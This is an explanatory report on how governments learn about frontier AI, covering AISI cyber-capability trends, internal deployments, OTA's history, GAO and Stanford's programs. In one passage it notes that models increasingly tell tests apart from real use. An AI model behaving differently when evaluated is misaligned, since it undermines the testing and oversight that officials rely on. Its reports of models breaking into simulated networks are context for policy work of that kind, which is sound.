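# How policymakers learn about frontier AI from the people who build and study it

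## Why officials know less than developers, and what an interface must do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build such systems. Governments have to decide how to regulate these systems and prepare for the dangers they may bring, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies hold many of the facts that would settle those decisions, and these facts change within months.

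Officials have long regulated things they did not fully understand. The World Economic Forum's *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking* (2019) traces concern about this back to the British scientist C. P. Snow, whose 1959 essay *The Two Cultures* described scientists and humanists as living in separate worlds. Legislators usually rely on staff or trusted colleagues who know the subject. This is not enough for frontier AI, because even a well-trained adviser cannot look up what a company has not published. So governments, universities and companies have built interfaces, which are lasting arrangements through which officials learn from the people who build or study a technology. For frontier AI, those people are frontier technologists, who may work in a company, a university or a government.

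### What each side can see

A developer's staff know what data went into training a model, which safety problems came up on the way and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays private, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The staff also use models that the public may never get. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, while two other Anthropic models scored 54.8% and 50.3%.

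Even when a model has a public version, the internal one may behave differently. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code or launch training runs. Companies also know how their own staff use the models. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the research non-profit METR checks an earlier Anthropic report and lists some of the private evidence behind that report: internal test suites, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of model use inside the company.

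Even developers do not fully understand their models. They cannot always predict what a new model will do, and researchers often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. An official who saw everything a company has would still find its experts unsure what some of it means.

Outside researchers work mainly with what companies release. They can question the public product and collect reports from users. They can study open-weight models more closely, because anyone can download the trained parameters, but these models trail the best closed ones. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most outside researchers can't build their own frontier model to study, since training one costs hundreds of millions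 of dollars. A test that finds no problems may also mislead, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

Outsiders have even less information about a system that stays inside the company, because there are no customer complaints or press reviews. Kwon and Casper compare this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

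Ministers and legislators get even less information. They rely on company announcements, news stories, submissions from interest groups, briefings by staff who have read some of these, and whatever the law requires companies to disclose. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents within 15 days and to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and makes developers register, though the register does not list their internal systems. The European Union's rules require a detailed report when a company puts a model on the market, but for purely internal systems, officials get mainly a high-level safety framework. A proposed federal law in the United States would let regulators demand code,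 data and the model itself, but they would first need enough information to know which company to ask.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Such reporting would help a government with the models it knows to ask about, but would not by itself provide people who can check the answers.

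### Five ideas and where they come from

Developers know things about their systems that officials do not know and cannot easily find out. Economists call this *information asymmetry*, an idea that became central to their field after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which the seller knows whether the car is a bad one and the buyer does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

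The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, and two co-editors put the phrase in the title of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then learned to improve their models by using more computing power on each answer, which the threshold does not count.

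Governments face a choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late to act well. The International AI Safety Report series brought a term for this choice, the *evidence dilemma*, into AI policy. David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980: people can steer a technology while it is young but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology has become hard to change. Acting early also carries a risk, since a bad rule can be hard to undo. An interface can shorten the wait for evidence, but it cannot eliminate the dilemma.

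*Capture* occurs when public decisions shift towards the interests of the firms they concern. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. Capture does not require bribery. For example, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit.

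Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is reassuring about public comments, but the study did not cover private meetings, and a count of citations does not measure influence.

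Tran and colleagues take their title from Roger Pielke Jr., whose 2007 book *The Honest Broker* classified the roles experts play in politics. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, while an *honest broker* sets out the range of options and evidence without pressing for one. The honest broker's role is hard to fill. One study that Tran and colleagues cite found that congressional committees and think tanks of opposing parties drew on largely different research, with only 5% of the cited papers cited by both sides.

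### How quickly a finding goes out of date

The pacing problem can be estimated roughly. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and a study appears *T* months after its tests, the systems in use on publication day are ahead of those tested by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a doubling time, *d*, of eight months, but only for "some areas". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) ties this figure to the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction. At that rate, a study that takes 24 months misses three doublings, so it describes systems one eighth as capable, on this measure, as those in use when it appears. A yearly report misses one and a half doublings and is behind by a factor of about 2.8.

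The eight-month estimate, which AISI made in November 2025, was soon outdated. By February 2026, AISI staff put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, as they later disclosed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

| Delay before publication | Factor behind, doubling every 8 months | Factor behind, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
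| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 8 | 34 |

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

The quantity that doubles is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need for it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. An eightfold increase in this length does not make a model eight times as dangerous. The estimates are also less reliable for long tasks, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which understates what the model can do, but without the limit models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length. AISI derived a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests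 on software tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests overstate what the models can do. OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks their own staff give to AI, and Naam compared these with task lengths projected from test scores. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. If real work is the right measure, a late report is less out of date than the table suggests. However, the data for this argument came from the companies, which is awkward for officials.

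The delay has practical effects, at least for cyber risk. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two models that broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* (2026), the NCSC advised that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier, some of them barely a year old, are now probably out of date.

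### Five questions for any interface

A body's access can range from the product any customer can buy to the company's private records. AISI tested the two GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which shows what they can do rather than what they will do for the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models, the raw text of the models' reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

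Officials also need the skill to interpret the information they get, which is easy to overlook when access is so hard to obtain. Anyone reading AISI's results has to know that the limit on text lowers scores, and that a perfect score may only mean the test was too easy. The skill required is rising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

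A body can take no money from a company and still lack independence if the company controls what it may publish. Anthropic had the right to redact private information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers could at least tell that evidence was missing and roughly how much.

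An interface must report quickly, because a finding can go out of date even when no new product has been released. After AISI had reported on Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the model that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. Anthropic's August report covered events up to mid-July, and Mowshowitz noted that a month's lag, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seemed long.

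An excellent report may not influence any decision. American agencies must by law consider the public comments they receive, but a study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues summarize, found that in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. A duty to consider advice is useful, but much weaker than a duty to act on it or explain a refusal.

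Relying on a company for access to its models can make a testing office less free to publish what it finds. Suppose a small country opens a publicly funded testing office, and a company lends it an unreleased model under an agreement that either side may cancel at any time. The testers find that the model can help a beginner attack a water plant, and they want to warn the minister publicly. The company calls the finding premature and mentions that it hasn't decided whether to lend the office its next model. If the office publishes, it may have to base its next report only on the product available to the public. If it softens the warning, it keeps its access, but the minister reads a text that the company has in effect edited. A law could compel the company to provide access, but the legislature would have to pass it first.

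METR has acknowledged a milder version of this bind. The four companies in its early 2026 exercise could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact private information or leave partway through without anyone announcing it. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

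### The main types of interface

Some interfaces are part of a legislature, such as a technology assessment office, which studies a technology's likely effects and the policy options. Universities explain research to officials through laboratories and reviews. Standing exchanges repeatedly bring companies, researchers and agencies together, while policy incubators help people turn ideas into workable proposals. Fellowships place technologists in government offices temporarily, as do secondments, in which their usual employer lends them out. Government testing institutes examine the models themselves, sometimes in pre-deployment testing, before the developer releases them. Expert panels write reports for governments on the state of the evidence. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm offers a product under temporarily relaxed rules while the regulator observes the results.

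## The US Office of Technology Assessment and the attempts to replace it

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, stopped funding it in 1995 and has argued about reviving it ever since. OTA grew out of a complaint, which would be familiar to anyone regulating AI, that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a government program and would spend its money. Senator Edward Bartlett made this objection in 1963, and *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, collects several others like it. The knowledge legislators lacked then was mostly in the executive branch, which ran the space and weapons programs, whereas knowledge of frontier AI is mostly in companies, which are harder for Congress to question.

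### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. Its yearly budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, and OTA also hired many outside contractors. Over 23 years it produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

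An assessment usually began with a request from a committee chair. The committee's senior minority member could also request one, but only through the chair. OTA's staff drew up a proposal, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The staff then hired contractors, partly to help define the question, and appointed an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The panel did not have to reach a consensus, because OTA's staff wrote the report. Outside reviewers read the draft, and the board cleared the final text for release. The report set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

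The 1972 law also gave OTA strong powers to collect information. Executive agencies had to supply it on request, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Since the board was evenly split, a subpoena needed votes from both parties. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to judge a technology from documents and expert advice.

### A paper on missile defense

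In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against ballistic missiles. The next year OTA published a background paper on it by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned its technical accuracy, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the program. OTA's director, John Gibbons, gave the paper to three reviewers, all of whom Heritage considered unsympathetic to missile defense. They commended the paper and advised against withdrawal, and OTA did not withdraw it.

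Congress responded with a spending law in late 1985 that ordered another OTA study, this one on whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack. The public version, released in 1988, warned of a serious chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, because nobody could fully test the software beforehand. Congress kept funding SDI but provided less each year than Reagan requested. OTA's work gave skeptical members technical arguments, but cost and arms control also influenced those votes, so no one can say how much of the reduction was due to OTA.

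The episode is still the best evidence that OTA could contradict a powerful department in the department's own field. It also made OTA enemies, including Senator Jesse Helms, who in 1988 called the office's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted".

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, agreed that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but argued that other agencies did the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office.

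The record after OTA closed is evidence against the charge that it duplicated other agencies' work. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after the closure, and only after Congress had set aside up to $500,000 for a trial. By April 2020 it had published 16. Congress at first made more use of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but its use soon fell back to the old level. Senator Daniel Inouye had warned in 1995 that the other agencies had their own jobs and faced cuts themselves. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reported that Congress had cut CRS by 29% and GAO by 41% since 1985.

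The complaint about slowness was better founded. Assessments could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, recalled in 2001 that reports often arrived well after the decision. Defenders replied that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda during a study. Representative Rush Holt said that many of the reports were still useful in 2006. Both replies are fair, but a report that stays useful for a decade can still arrive too late for the vote it was meant to inform.

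Critics who accused OTA of bias had some grounds in its early years. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA, and in 1977 the board's Republican vice chair quit amid charges that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the board later stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and that Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of party fights. Even Heritage's 1984 attack found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. The scholar Richard Sclove argued that choosing questions and criteria always involves value judgments, which OTA's neutral presentation could hide. That is true of any adviser, and the record does not show that OTA's later work regularly favored one party.

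Budget cutting explains why OTA closed when it did, but saving money cannot have been the only motive. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) on about a third less money. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the plan did not become law.

The Federation of American Scientists blames the office's closure on a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress had ever used it. The rules for requesting studies made this likely. Committee chairs could request an assessment directly, but no House Republican had chaired a committee during the forty years of Democratic control. When House Republicans took power, few had any reason to defend the office.

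### The team at the Government Accountability Office

At Congress's urging, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projects that the team will have grown from 49 staff to 175, which would make it larger than OTA was under its legal staffing cap. Only part of the team works on assessments, because it also audits federal science programs. It published 32 assessments between 2019 and February 2025.

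GAO's April 2026 list contains 44 assessments, finished or under way, eight of which have AI in the title. Most of the eight concern uses of AI, such as drug development and medical diagnostics. Three are about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and cover how companies develop it commercially, how they train it, and how it affects people and the environment.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the third of these, shows how the old problems have persisted. GAO worked on it from November 2023 to April 2025, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the project database of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices. An OTA study took about as long. At the doubling times that AISI measured, the length of cyber task an AI system can complete would grow between fourfold and twelvefold in those 17 months.

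GAO also lacked information from the companies, and working faster would not have solved that. After 17 months, it told Congress that companies generally did not report how much energy and water generative AI used. It also found that definitive statements about the risks to people were difficult to make, partly because developers had not disclosed some key technical information. GAO has wide legal access to the records of federal agencies but very little to those of private companies. Like OTA, GAO listed policy options, including leaving policy as it was. Another option was for developers to publish details of their models and energy use, though GAO noted that they might regard these as proprietary.

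GAO has quicker products. It produces two-page "Spotlights" in three months, and in 2024 it gave members of Congress 90 technical consultations, some within 24 hours. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), on AI agents, explained what agents do and why policymakers worry about misuse and lost jobs. Its first takeaway was that current agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development. That takeaway is useful to a legislator in September 2025, but someone has to keep checking whether it is still true.

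The team's future is also less secure than its growth suggests, because no statute establishes it. In June 2025 GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that a proposed budget cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, or 63% of the agency's workforce, and undo the build-up of scientific expertise, as MeriTalk reported. Congress kept GAO's funding flat instead. But Williams Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that even with the increase it requested, GAO would have to reduce its staff to 10.2% below the level at the end of fiscal year 2024.

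### A one-year network of universities

Erica Fuchs, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, tried a different approach. She assembled a team from many universities around a question and brought in companies and agencies as the work went on. In *Turning a Policy Idea into a Pilot Project*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Fuchs traced the idea to two pandemic shortages. In the case of masks, officials had asked the five biggest makers about their capacity and concluded that the country had half the capacity it needed. One of Fuchs's students collected the public listings of small and medium-sized manufacturers and found almost twice the capacity the government had counted.

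Officials then asked for the same exercise on computer chips, where they suspected manufacturers of hiding spare capacity. The engineers on Fuchs's team told them that this was the wrong question. Manufacturers had tied each chip design to a single production line, so a factory with spare capacity could not take over another's work. Neither more data on capacity nor a survey of companies by people who did not understand how chips are made would have revealed this.

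Fuchs proposed a permanent national capability for such work. The House included the proposal in its version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chip making, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, then suggested applying for a pilot grant. Fuchs had four weeks to write the application and understood that about $3 million to $4 million was available. The ten-page application named 22 lead researchers at 13 universities, and the money arrived four weeks later.

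The NSF grant covered only academics. The Sloan Foundation, a private charity, paid for meetings at which companies and agencies could respond to early results. The researchers learned about the politics as well as the technology from these meetings. They had expected companies such as Intel to oppose their findings on chips, but Intel supported them. It is useful to know that a company agrees with a finding, but this does not show that the finding is right, particularly when the government is about to subsidize the industry.

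The teams finished their demonstration studies in six months, which was very fast by OTA's standards. About 21 reviewers from universities, industry and government checked the studies, and a separate group reviewed the whole report, which the network published in September 2023. The report contained the studies, a list of things the researchers could not yet analyze, and a plan for continuing. But the network had no statute, no permanent budget and no committee obliged to read its work, and the permanent version was still only planned when Fuchs gave the interview after publication.

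Fuchs founded the project, and Fuchs's account offers more evidence that policymakers were interested in the work than that it affected their decisions. Before the pilot, a brief on chips went from the White House economic advisers to the White House science office and then to the Defense and Commerce departments, but Fuchs could not identify a decision that it changed. The approach would also need to be adapted for frontier AI, because the project found the missing mask makers through public listings, and no comparable listing describes a model that a company uses only internally.

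### Bills to bring the office back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The board would again have the power to subpoena documents, in principle including those of AI companies. The law also bars OTA from running laboratories, so the office could not test models itself. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, Takano (2024) asked for the same amount. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats endorsed a letter that also requested it, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Six million dollars is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget in 2019 prices.

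Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a new bill on October 29, 2026, to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) describes the office as a source of independent advice on AI, biotechnology and fusion energy. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could work there for up to a year.

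The two-week rule addresses the complaint that OTA was slow, but it could revive the complaint about duplication. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office wrote when it closed, distinguished OTA's deep technical studies from the rapid information that CRS provided. An office that mainly gives quick answers would be closer to CRS, and to GAO's consultations, than OTA was. The bill would require the new office to coordinate with both agencies. Staff on leave from AI companies would bring current knowledge, but they could have a conflict of interest because they would have jobs to return to at those companies.

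A more modest plan is to strengthen GAO's existing team. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would write the team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. It would also require the team to tell every new Congress which technologies it can analyze, which might help with the lack of demand that weakened OTA. In July 2026, the commission, which advises Congress, was still looking for members to introduce the bill.

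Takano's bill specifies no funding, and earlier bills to revive OTA did not advance. Takano introduced the current bill about two months before the end of the session in early January 2027. If Congress does not pass it by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

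## Stanford's technology review and Tech Futures Lab: a university as go-between

Stanford University does some of the work that OTA once did, though Congress does not choose the topics. Its scholars have run courses for congressional staff since 2014. They have published the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, a guide for policymakers to ten fields of technology, since 2023, and in 2026 they opened the Tech Futures Lab to help leaders anticipate technological shocks. Stanford is in Silicon Valley, and its faculty, researchers and former students founded Alphabet, Nvidia and many other companies. It therefore knows the industry well but also has close ties to companies that Congress may want to regulate.

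### Who writes the review

The School of Engineering, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank on campus, jointly produce the review. Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* reports that Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who directs Hoover, began by inviting professors from across the university to a series of lunches and then a dinner at her home. Her model was the early nuclear era, when physicists and policy experts worked together on the dangers of the bomb.

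*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes how it is produced. A tenured professor leads the work on each field and presents it in a seminar to the other contributors and the advisory board, some of whom specialize in quite different subjects. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview faculty and draft background material. According to a Hoover Institution email about the previous edition, Rice said that the scientists explain the technology and Hoover's policy experts explain its implications.

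The 2026 edition covers AI, biotechnology, cryptography and computer security, energy, materials science, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. Each field's chapter explains the basics, then recent advances and likely developments, and ends with considerations for policymakers. According to the AI chapter, even the most advanced models fail in unpredictable ways and have weaknesses that attackers can exploit and developers cannot easily fix. Two closing chapters look across the fields, and one of them discusses "frontier bias", the mistaken belief that only the newest technologies can transform society.

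The review makes no specific policy recommendations. Its co-chairs (Rice, engineering dean Jennifer Widom and political scientist Amy Zegart) write that Washington already has plenty of forgotten reports full of them. The review comes close to the honest broker's role, but it doesn't set out policy options as OTA's reports did. Its AI chapter should help a legislator understand the technology better, but the legislator will still need someone else to lay out the options.

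The co-chairs do take some positions in their foreword, arguing that the United States should lead the world in innovation and that federal spending on basic research has fallen too far. Many scientists would agree about research funding, but Stanford is one of the universities that would receive the money. Hoover also publishes recommendations elsewhere, including a report by the historian Philip Zelikow, released on December 2, 2026, that draws on private workshops with leading AI companies and governments. Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust* summarizes his argument that industry should sponsor an independent institute to share safety practices and standards because there is no time to wait for formal federal regulation. An official who deals with Hoover may therefore receive both a reference book and a policy program from it.

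Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican, joined the launch of the 2026 edition in the Capitol on January 28. Widom said at the event that about a third of officials' questions concerned AI when the project began, and that the share now seemed to be 95% (Hoover Institution, 2026). AI gets one of the book's ten technology chapters. The co-chairs chose breadth and call the book an introductory course, and Widom urged people to read about biotechnology too. Breadth suits legislators, who vote on many subjects, but it leaves little room for the detail that an official writing rules for frontier AI would need.

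The book covers developments through December 2025, so by December 2026 it was a year out of date, a long delay at the pace of AI progress AISI has measured. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who advised the project, warned at the outset that a yearly report would not be enough, so the team also gives briefings. In the year before the 2026 edition, it briefed people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies.

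### Courses for congressional staff

Zegart, the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin and Russell Wald, now HAI's executive director, founded Stanford's first congressional boot camp in 2014, according to Stanford HAI. HAI has run one devoted to AI since 2022. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* used staffers' mandatory travel disclosures to count attendance: 24 people in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, with the parties almost evenly represented. The Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp* reported that applications rose by 40% in 2023 and that HAI increased the planned number of places from 24 to 28.

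Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the August 2026 course, lists 24 staff. Over three days they had 15 sessions, most an hour long, on subjects including training data, chips, AI safety and robustness, governance, health care, schools, energy, law and AI agents. They also visited a robotics center and a national laboratory. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke with Rice and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about "U.S.-led innovation" at a dinner.

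Twenty-four people is a tiny share of the congressional workforce, but some of them have influential jobs. The 2026 group included the aide who handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the bill to rebuild OTA, as well as aides to Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley and the chief clerk of the Senate committee that writes spending bills. Staff in these jobs draft the text that members vote on. If the course changes how they understand a model evaluation or a chip rule, it could affect a law within months, though its influence could also disappear when they change jobs.

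HAI reaches far more people online. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) reports more than 10,000 registrations over three years for a lecture series it runs with the General Services Administration, which provides common services to federal agencies. More than 3,500 government employees enrolled in 2024. A separate course for public servants around the world had enrolled over 1,700. HAI also brought 35 California policymakers to campus for a day in December 2024. These figures count people who signed up or came, and signing up for an online lecture takes much less commitment than spending three days in California.

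### The Tech Futures Lab

The Hewlett Foundation, a private charity, gave Hoover $2.5 million to launch the Tech Futures Lab. The grant also helps pay for a yearly meeting of government leaders, technology executives and academics, according to the Hoover Institution. Zegart and Lin lead the lab with Maria Langan Riekhof, who previously headed the CIA's Red Cell, a unit created after the September 11 attacks to challenge the agency's assumptions.

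Riekhof and Lin (2026) give the lab's working definition in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. A strategic technological surprise is a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It must catch policymakers in the area unprepared. A surprise can come at any stage of a technology's life. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Soldiers in Ukraine turned hobby drones into weapons. Asbestos had long been used in industry before its link to cancer forced new regulation. Some technologies spread faster than regulators can write rules, or become disruptive only in combination with others, as the internet did once people had cheap computers and smartphones.

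Under this definition, whether a surprise counts as strategic depends to some extent on how policymakers respond, a weakness that Riekhof and Lin partly acknowledge. The lab might therefore never include a dangerous development that officials dismissed, although such a case could be especially worth studying.

Riekhof and Lin recommend several ways to reduce surprise. One is scanning, which means continuously monitoring academic papers, patents and international commerce for signs of a new capability. There is plenty of material, but it is hard to pick out what matters. Scenario exercises let planners work through a possible shock during a calm period, while they still have time to find weak points in their organizations and prepare a response. In a red team, scientists and engineers take a rival's place and look for ways to reach a goal under the rival's constraints. If they know too little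 about the rival, they end up making the choices they would make themselves.

The paper also proposes an institutional devil's advocate, named after the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The advocate's job would be to make leaders consider and prepare for events they think unlikely. Intelligence agencies have used contrarian units for decades. But Riekhof and Lin only give examples of their methods and don't show how often the methods prevent a surprise.

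The lab tried some of these techniques at its first retreat, on June 23 and 24, 2026, with people from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. According to the agenda (Hoover Institution, 2026), participants first sorted advances that might come in the next ten years into probable, possible and long-shot, and discussed what might speed them up or hold them back. The next morning they debated controversial assumptions in pairs of opposing arguments, then wrote scenarios of how technologies might disrupt fields such as health care, education and geopolitics. In an exercise called "Problem Solved: Now What?", they considered what would follow if the world overcame one of its major challenges. At the end they voted on topics for future work.

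The scenarios took the form of "what if" questions. Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?* gives examples such as armed groups acquiring unmanned weapons at scale, and Google, Meta and Tesla becoming more powerful than the US government. One participant questioned whether "race" was the right word for the competition between the United States and China, since it has no finish line and other countries might enter.

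These exercises may loosen fixed ideas, but it will be hard to tell whether they worked. According to the Hoover Institution's summary (2026), the retreat aimed to explore plausible futures rather than make specific forecasts. Forecasters can learn from their errors when a forecast has a date and a probability, but "what if" questions can't be checked that way. Ten years is also a long horizon for a technology whose testers measure progress in months.

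The lab planned to hold crisis exercises for technology executives later in 2026, like those government officials have long used. These would fill a gap, because a company may be the first to discover a crisis involving its own model. By early December neither Stanford nor Hoover appeared to have published an account of one. The lab may have held the exercises in private or postponed them.

### Did DeepSeek surprise Washington for lack of contact?

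The lab's founding example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 could work through problems in steps, and anyone could download it. A week after the release, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Many people in Washington had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, partly because American export controls denied it the best chips. According to Stanford University, its researchers had seen China's progress coming for months, and Zegart concluded that "surprises are not surprises to everybody".

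Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock to a lack of frequent contact between officials and the researchers who had a more accurate picture. They argue that the information was available in papers, patents and commercial activity.

DeepSeek's own releases support the claim that the information was public. In February 2024 it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced a training method it later used for R1. The method saves computing power by comparing several of a model's answers to the same question instead of using a second model to estimate how good each answer is. In May 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V2 and a paper on how it had reduced the memory needed to run the model. Chinese competitors responded to the model's low price by cutting their own prices. In November DeepSeek released a preview of R1. By DeepSeek's figures, the preview beat o1-preview, the reasoning model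 that OpenAI had released two months earlier, on two well-known mathematics tests.

The clearest warning came on December 26, 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek wrote in the technical report that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Officials could therefore have read about the method eleven months before R1's release, but about the cheap training run less than four weeks before. Even a well-informed government would have had little time to act in those weeks, which included the New Year holiday and the last weeks of an outgoing administration.

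It is less clear that researchers in general recognized what was coming. Riekhof and Lin cite a February 2025 discussion among Stanford faculty to show that R1 did not shock most researchers, and a March 2025 article for the public signs of China's progress. Both appeared after R1's release, when it was easy to see which of the many 2024 papers had mattered. A warning dated before January 2025 would be much stronger evidence.

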